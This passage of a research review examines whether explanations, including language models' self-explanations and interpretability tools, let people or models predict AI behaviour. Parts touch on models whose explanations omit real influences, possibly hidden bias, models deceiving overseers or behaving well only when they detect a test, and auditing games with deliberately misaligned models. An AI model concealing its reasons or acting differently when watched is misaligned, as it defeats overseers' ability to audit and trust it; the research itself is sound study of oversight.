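Some of the 66% probably came from what people already knew about alcohol. In another experiment, with 184 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. People's predictions then matched the alcohol app's decisions only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 52% for the chemical app. Many apparently still expected the alcohol app to be right, even though they had just seen it get 16 cases wrong. Hase and Bansal guard against this problem by using an equal mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

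Counterfactual explanations worked better than reasons when people made their own decisions. Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described them, and to say whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The participants' decisions agreed with the app's correct judgements more often after counterfactual explanations than after reasons. But counterfactual explanations worked better in only eight of the 16 cases, and reasons in six.

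Explanations seem to have helped more when they mentioned danger. People did better with whichever explanation mentioned being over the limit, which was the counterfactual when the driver was under it and the reason when the driver was over it. The advantage of counterfactuals also disappeared when the app's decisions were wrong.

### Learning which inputs work

How-to explanations may be more useful for getting a good outcome than for predicting one. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with a game in which players fed a group of imaginary animals leaves from five plants, and a model calculated whether the group grew or shrank. In the harder version, adding leaves of one plant, up to five, helped only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third.

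Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for a harder version of the game and another 45 for an easier one, in which only two plants mattered. They added the easier version to see whether players without explanations could learn at all, because those in the harder version had learned so little. Each player chose 12 meals and saw a summary after every second one. About half also saw counterfactual explanations, which showed how they could have changed each meal to get a better result. Overall, these players performed better and found the feedback more usable.

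This study used explanations from a real algorithm, while many others use examples that researchers wrote by hand. But a larger group of animals doesn't prove that a player understood the model, because the player could have copied the suggested meals. Researchers could tell the difference by asking players to predict the effect of meals that nobody had suggested.

### Stating an output and naming a change

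*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave both prediction tests to 340 people recruited online. The study excluded another 300 who failed questions about the display, so its results describe people who could at least read the explanations. Each participant predicted 40 outputs of a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms by six attributes. In another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the output by changing one attribute as little as possible.

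The explanations approximated the whole network. Some people saw a list of weights, others saw a small decision tree, and the rest saw sometimes one and sometimes the other. The explanations agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so someone who followed one perfectly would score about 90%.

People who used the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs when it was on the screen and 63.9% when it was hidden. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember. The wine results support this, since people relying on memory scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with the tree. For mushrooms, though, people scored only 65.6% even when they could see the weights, so hiding them may have done little harm partly because they weren't helping much.

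Every participant saw explanations in some trials, so even in the trials without them, participants had already learned from earlier ones. The experiment therefore compares explanations with one another and with remembered explanations, but not with never having seen one.

People were worse at naming a change that would reverse the network's output than at predicting the output. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts when the explanation used weights and 26.8% when it used the tree. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

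The tree may have led people to make changes that were too small. It gives exact thresholds, and people who used it made more cautious edits. But the tree only approximates the network, so moving an attribute just past the tree's threshold may not change the network's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how participants reasoned, and larger changes succeeded more often in its simulations. This is a practical reason for the safety margin that Ustun and colleagues suggested for loan applicants.

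The interviews before the main experiment also showed that some people took a shortcut by repeating a change they had made in an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. By the computer model's estimate, people used this shortcut for about 43% of the edits they made with the tree, and it was the least successful strategy.

### A robot teammate in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested whether explanations help people predict a robot and whether they help people work with it. A person and a simulated robot worked together in the video game Minecraft to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot could collect wood and stone and make some items, but only the person could build.

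The robot used one small decision tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. Each tree had at most two tests on any path. The tree for choosing actions had a different version for each of the game's five building phases.

Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. The first showed the game from the robot's viewpoint, with no explanation. The second added a short status line, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed the robot's decision trees, with the current path highlighted. Readers can work out answers to what-if and how-to questions from a decision tree because it contains the whole rule, though it doesn't answer them directly.

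In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the game stopped for a SAGAT test. The level 3 questions covered all three kinds of prediction:

- What will the robot do next if the player repeats their current action?
- If the chest contains ten pieces of wood, what should the player do to make the robot chop more?
- What conditions would make the robot mine cobblestone?

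None of the displays improved answers about the current state of the game, which people could already see. The status line and the tree both improved answers about how the robot made decisions, and the tree improved them more. Only the tree significantly improved predictions compared with no explanation. This makes sense because a status line shows what the robot is doing now but not what conditions would change it.

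The second experiment tested whether the displays helped people build faster. Its 30 participants were aged 18 to 23 and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each first built the house alone while the robot stood idle. Their times fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues labeled novices (13 people) and experts (17 people). Everyone then built the house three times with the robot, using a different display each time. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the programming was always the same.

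Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with the tree or no explanation. The tree, which had improved predictions in the first experiment, gave them no significant advantage over having no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them.

Paleja and colleagues also varied how much of the robot's reasoning people saw. Half the participants saw only how the robot chose its own actions, and the other half also saw its guess about what they were doing, such as building or crafting. People with the status line saw the guess as another short phrase, and people with the tree saw it as a second tree. Experts who saw the guess were significantly slower than experts who didn't, and it made no significant difference to novices, although it could in principle help a player notice that the robot had misunderstood them.

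The groups were small, and Paleja and colleagues divided people into novices and experts only after seeing their solo building times. The two experiments also used different people, so nobody knows whether the builders who read the tree could predict the robot any better. Still, the evidence is enough to show that researchers can't infer how well people do the work from how well they predict the robot, and have to measure the work directly.

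### Why better predictions may not lead to better work

Reading explanations takes attention away from the task. The observers in the first Minecraft experiment only had to watch, while the builders had to collect materials and place blocks. The same problem may explain why the nuclear operators missed deviations in a plant when they had extra screens to monitor.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that paying attention to the displays hurt experts more than it helped, because they could already anticipate a robot designed to be helpful. But participants' ratings of their own workload didn't differ significantly between displays. The questionnaire may have missed a real difference, or the displays may have slowed people down without making the work feel harder.

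A person's expertise affects how much an explanation helps and how long it takes to use. A novice who doesn't know what the robot is doing can act on a short status line at once, while an expert may gain nothing from it. A tree contains more information than either needs while building, though it might help someone who studied it beforehand.

Trust can improve even when performance doesn't. Across both groups, participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. Participants who didn't see the robot's guesses about them also trusted it more with the tree. These ratings favored the tree even though it slowed experts down and gave novices no clear benefit.

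Trust does more damage when the system's advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that was correct in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice from each type of data it used, together with explanations. These weren't what-if explanations, but the experiment shows how a richer display can affect people's decisions:

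| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the appropriate choice overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall improvement came because people followed the AI more often. They didn't get better at telling good advice from bad, and they accepted more of the bad advice. If these acceptance rates stayed the same for an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the richer display would lower appropriate choices from 53.4% to 52.2%. The two displays would lead to equally many appropriate choices if the AI were right about 47% of the time.

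Being able to predict a model doesn't solve this problem either. Kuhl and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict a clear model with few features, but were worse at noticing its mistakes. Noticing a mistake requires separate knowledge. The clerk may reproduce every loan score and still not know that an applicant's recorded debt is out of date.

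Counterfactual explanations may carry a similar risk when a chatbot presents them. *Show Me How* (2025) found signs that novices relied too heavily on counterfactual explanations supplemented by a chatbot, while people who knew more about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious. The study didn't measure over-reliance directly, so its findings are a reason to test for the problem but don't show how large it is.

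One possible remedy is to explain why the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations led to less over-reliance than explanations that only supported the AI's answer. It proposes showing them only when a user's trust is high. A what-if answer could sometimes serve this purpose. If the loan system approves someone with an income of 41 and a debt of 10, the clerk might also see that it would have refused at a debt of 11. The clerk would then have a good reason to check the debt figure before paying out the loan.

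## Does a language model's own explanation show what it would do?

LIME and similar methods explain a model from outside, by testing how its output changes when the input changes. A language model can also write an explanation of its own output. If a bank's model refuses a loan and a clerk asks why, the model might write that the applicant's debt is too high for their income. This *self-explanation* gives a reason, which is level 2 information, but the clerk can also use it to make predictions. For example, the clerk might expect the model to approve someone with the same income and much less debt.

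That prediction could be wrong. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can sound convincing without matching how the model makes decisions.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured the *counterfactual simulatability* of models' self-explanations, which is how well an explanation of one output lets an observer predict the model's outputs on counterfactual inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes the test if the model gives that answer, even though it is false.

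GPT-4 failed this test on a question about BLTs, which contain bacon. It said they are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues use two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer that the observer inferred from the explanation.
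- *Generality* is how varied those questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

Precision and generality both leave out questions that the explanation doesn't help to answer. Suppose a program writes ten related questions, the explanation implies an answer to six, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those. Precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the average similarity between the six questions is 0.4, generality is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. An explanation needs to score well on both, since a very narrow one can be precise because it covers few cases.

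For yes/no questions, the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision was not much higher when the models reasoned step by step before answering than when they explained their answers afterwards. It also did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

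Longer outputs are harder to test because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into pieces of information and measures precision, the share of those pieces that appear in the new output. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotes, but its summary of another article includes only the event, precision is one half. Average precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

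The medical result is less certain because the program that split up the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time. The news result may also be less impressive than it looks, because a reader would expect any competent summary to include the key event, even without an explanation.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this problem by testing observers with and without the explanation. They then divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

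normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation reduced the observer's errors by 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same gain, since 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit, and explained its answers. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted the original model's answer for another case that differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 such pairs of questions from seven datasets.

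Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models wrote more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% with its explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

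Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information about its own behaviour that other models' explanations don't. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
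|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, even when the other model was stronger, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write any such reasoning.

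Still, explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from information that any capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

### Explanations that mislead

An average gain can hide explanations that do harm. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

In one example, a moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course. It explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues then swapped the men and women. The principle still implied staying on course, but GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

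Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the models gave misleading explanations mostly because they had trouble putting into words how they used the relevant information. In most of the feature-level results, the changes most likely to produce misleading explanations did not involve protected characteristics. When models predicted incomes, changes in education and occupation raised the risk, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. However, explanations were least helpful on the moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6% compared with 43% for diabetes, which could suggest that the models were hiding a bias.

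The models also had no clear incentive to hide their reasons in these tests, so the results don't show how well explanations would work if a model were trying to deceive its overseers.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Each person saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

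With these explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous, and so changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations helped more when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question.

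Explanations appeared to help language models acting as judges far more than they helped people. They raised the accuracy of a weaker judge by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and that of a stronger judge by 15 to 16. But the model judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, while people always had to guess. Some of the models' gain may therefore come from answering more often.

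The judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the judges' gains are weak evidence about human users. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, but on the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied.

### Which kinds of explanation help most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced an output. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. A program altered parts of each passage to find which parts affected the answer, then reported the most influential sentence or words. Another language model predicted how each model would answer a different question about the same passage.

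The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly. Each range covers the three models.

| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
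| Most influential words | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The explanation written after the answer, which users would normally see, helped much less than quoting the most influential sentence. Rewriting the attributions to read more smoothly didn't make them more useful.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but about three-quarters of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. The benefit presumably carried over because the reasoning helped the judge understand the passage.

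This may also be why step-by-step reasoning had no advantage in the January study. Those questions drew on general knowledge, so there was no shared passage for the reasoning to clarify.

### The test questions affect the result

In the January study, the choice of follow-up question affected people's accuracy much more than the explanations did:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
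|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

Explanations gave no benefit on questions written by language models but a gain of 6 points on questions with added context, so a study's finding could depend on which type of question it used. Each row covers only 100 predictions, though, so differences of this size are not reliable.

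A follow-up question can also be too far from the original. Mayne, Kang and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so the explanation could be accurate and still not help. They avoided this problem, and the impossible cases that random edits can produce, by using similar cases from real datasets.

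Even with sensible questions, an observer may ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using language models as observers. Like Hase and Bansal, they balanced correct and incorrect outputs, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only a task description and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation.

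Adding explanations often left observers' predictions unchanged. This was clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where they found it harder to solve the task themselves.

Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". But Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring "explanation" then simply revealed which class each label stood for and gave the observer no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline in every test with hidden class names, to see whether real explanations score higher.

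Tests built from simple yes/no cases may also make self-explanations look more useful than they are for surprising behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviours in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations by models without special training gave none of the five observers any advantage.

### Can a model name a change that would alter its answer?

Backward questions are easier to check. If a model claims that a certain edit would have changed its answer, a researcher can submit the edited input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer and the request for an edit can't influence the result.

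Suppose a language model refuses an applicant with an income of 40 thousand euros and a debt of 15 thousand, but would approve the same applicant with any debt up to 10 thousand. If its explanation is that a debt of 0 would have led to approval, that is correct, but the applicant might repay 10 thousand euros more than necessary. If its explanation is that a debt of 14 thousand would have been low enough, the applicant repays 1 thousand and is refused again.

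Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found both kinds of error. Seven models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether houses cost more than $1.5 million and whether patients had heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could test every combination of input values and find the smallest edit that changed a model's prediction.

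When asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. The edits from OpenAI's o3 always worked, but 46% of its edits to move a house into the higher price category described the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On average, the models found the smallest working edit only 3% of the time.

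When asked for the smallest edit, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest working edit in 15% of cases across the three tasks.

In a separate test, o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to the original, so the problem was not arithmetic. In 30 samples of written reasoning, one version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Instructing it to predict itself raised the share of working edits only from 21% to 23%.

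An edit can also fail because the task is hard. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a problem about a box that starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the total. The model correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked, since 2 × (3 × 3.5 + 2) = 25.

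On such mathematics problems, most of the tested models produced the target answer less than 10% of the time. The rate rose sharply when the original answer and the request stayed in the conversation. Testing in the same conversation would therefore have made the models look much better at predicting themselves.

On some tasks, larger models are better at editing a text to reverse their own answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement followed from another, then edited the text to try to reverse their answers. The table shows how often the edits worked, averaged over three ways of asking.

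| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Statements | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Statements | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, however, had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone can make a bad review positive by changing "dull" to "engaging", but giving the exact age at which a model starts to predict that a person has a high income requires knowledge of that model.

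The edits in the September study generally stayed close to the original text. But Kalyvas and colleagues didn't search for the smallest edit that would have worked, so their study doesn't show how many of the changes were unnecessary. Such a search would be very difficult with ordinary text.

They also found that an explanation can look better but reverse the model's answer less often. In one version of the test, they told the models to list the words behind their answer and then change only those words. For film reviews, this made Qwen 2.5 32B's edits smaller, and more of them changed words that people had marked as important, but the share that reversed the model's answer fell from 92% to 82%.

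A company that wants to give people this kind of advice can rerun the model with each suggested edit before showing the edit to anyone. If the edit works, the company can try smaller ones. It then uses the model's self-explanation only as the starting point for a search, and relies on the reruns for evidence that an edit works.

### Does good prediction mean that an explanation is faithful?

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour, and they treat their normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness. But an explanation could also help for other reasons. In their experiment, explanations by models that had no part in the decision helped almost as much.

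In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. They also object to tests that change an input to see whether the output changes, because a model may answer differently by chance or because of a missing comma, and artificial inputs may contain patterns that it can exploit.

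Some of these objections have partial answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used real cases instead of artificial ones, and measured how much randomness limited the result for two models. A model's own explanations had a small advantage, which is evidence against the claim that models have no access at all to how they decide. However, a model could pass this test by knowing its general habits without being able to report what caused a particular answer.

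*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether models' explanations mention a known influence on their answers. Before some multiple-choice questions, the prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This raised three models' rate of giving that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet of the four models whose explanations were checked, three attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

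These explanations left out something that had clearly influenced many answers. Eftekharizadeh points out two possible causes. The process that writes the explanation may not use the information about the expert, or it may use that information without mentioning it. Both would produce the same text, so reading more explanations can't show which is correct. Tests of the models' internal activity didn't show this either.

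Someone who only needs to predict the model can ignore that distinction, but the omission still matters. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because a note in the file calls the applicant unreliable, but gives high debt as the reason. The explanation could still help a clerk predict what the model would do with other debts, and so score well on a test that varies income and debt, but it would fail on a test that removes the note. A normalised gain therefore supports an explanation only for the kinds of change that the test included.

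Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside prediction tests because they consider such tests to be based on faithfulness and plausibility. They want researchers to measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, but also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Requiring faithfulness may be too strict for predictions. An explanation by another model can be safe to use if observers have found it reliable on similar cases. Faithfulness matters more when the new case is unlike any they have tested, because past accuracy then gives little reason to rely on the explanation.

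An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict an answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to behave consistently with their explanations, treats an explanation as a way to predict behavior. In its example, a model's explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can predict that the model will refuse a harmless history question about a bomb and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

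## Can training or tools that read a model's internals improve prediction?

A language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer, so researchers have tried reading the model's internal activity instead of its words. They have also tried training models to predict or explain themselves better. To test either approach, they need behaviours whose causes they have tested experimentally.

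In most earlier tests, the researchers planted the cause of the model's behaviour themselves, for example by adding an expert's opinion to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to find causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, then runs experiments to find the cause.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

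1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours. For each one it writes a yes/no question that another model can answer from a single response.
3. An agent running on Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the behaviour's rate has changed. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits, some to confirm its favoured explanation and some to test rival ones.
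4. Opus scores how well the experiments support the explanation, in five separate readings. Karvonen and colleagues keep the investigation if the average score is at least 8 out of 10.

One flagged behaviour was Gemma's random-number mistake. Its rate fell from 87% to 3% when the inputs "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and 20% of the time with "range" and "offset". Removing the surrounding code made little difference (93%). The agent concluded that names suggesting a range override the arithmetic, which Gemma had worked through correctly. An investigation like this costs about $2.

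Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results, because many of the agent's written explanations probably miss something. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. Renaming the inputs gives a true claim. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did lowered the error rate only to 73%, so a claim about that edit would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate to 43%, a change between the two limits, so that edit can't be used.

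The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance, because each comes from an edit that the agent picked as worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that didn't replicate. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

### Three tools, no improvement

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations, a model's internal lists of numbers:

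- An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it, so the description has to preserve information about the original.
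- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. It could not run the edited prompt or alter the activations, since either would have largely revealed the answer.

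The table shows the results for Opus and two other predictors. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
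| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini significantly worse. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy went from about 73% to about 72%. The tool mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result, but nothing they tried produced a benefit. They repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. They varied the number of queries and the amount of text each query covered, which gave scores between 0.012 below and 0.004 above those from the transcript alone. They restored the claims they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

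### Why the tools didn't help

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what Opus could already infer from the transcript. Adding them to its predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

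Sometimes a tool did give the predictor new information. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't indicate that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. The predictor was right to lower it, because the edit didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

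In another case, the autoencoder misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor rated the default setting as probably irrelevant. With the transcript alone, it had leaned towards the right answer.

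Sparse autoencoders also produce too much output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. Averaging the activations over a whole turn before extracting features leaves far fewer to read, and a language model preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time. Averaging might reduce the noise, but it doesn't show which feature caused the behaviour.

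Activations may also not contain the causal information at all, and recovering it may require studying the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues leave this open, as well as whether better tools or better ways of using them would succeed.

### Tools do better at finding planted behaviours

The same kinds of tool had done well in *auditing games*, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to discover it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural-language autoencoder did better than those without one when investigating an intentionally misaligned model.

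Fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has a secret word it must not reveal, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't work for Gemma's random-number mistake, because the cause is two ordinary words in the prompt. Success in an auditing game is therefore poor evidence that a tool can predict the effect of an edit.

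Tools might still help by suggesting explanations for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when the behaviour is already known. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with their tool, leaving out the causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are very few, though, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

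### When nobody can run the edited prompt

Nobody needs a tool to answer the questions in this test, because anyone who can query Gemma can rename the inputs and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues make this point, and use questions with checkable answers as a stand-in for cases where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

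In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, one of the researchers, apparently Samuel Marks, says the result is evidence against the tools but doesn't directly test the strongest case for them. Ideally, a researcher would find out whether a model would harm someone outside a test by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the behaviour changed. But a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone is hard to build. CHIVE, by contrast, selects behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, which favours methods that use only inputs and outputs.

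Still, some of CHIVE's cases were a fair test of the tools. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom cut that to 4 of 30. A tool could in principle have revealed that the show's position affected the model's choice.

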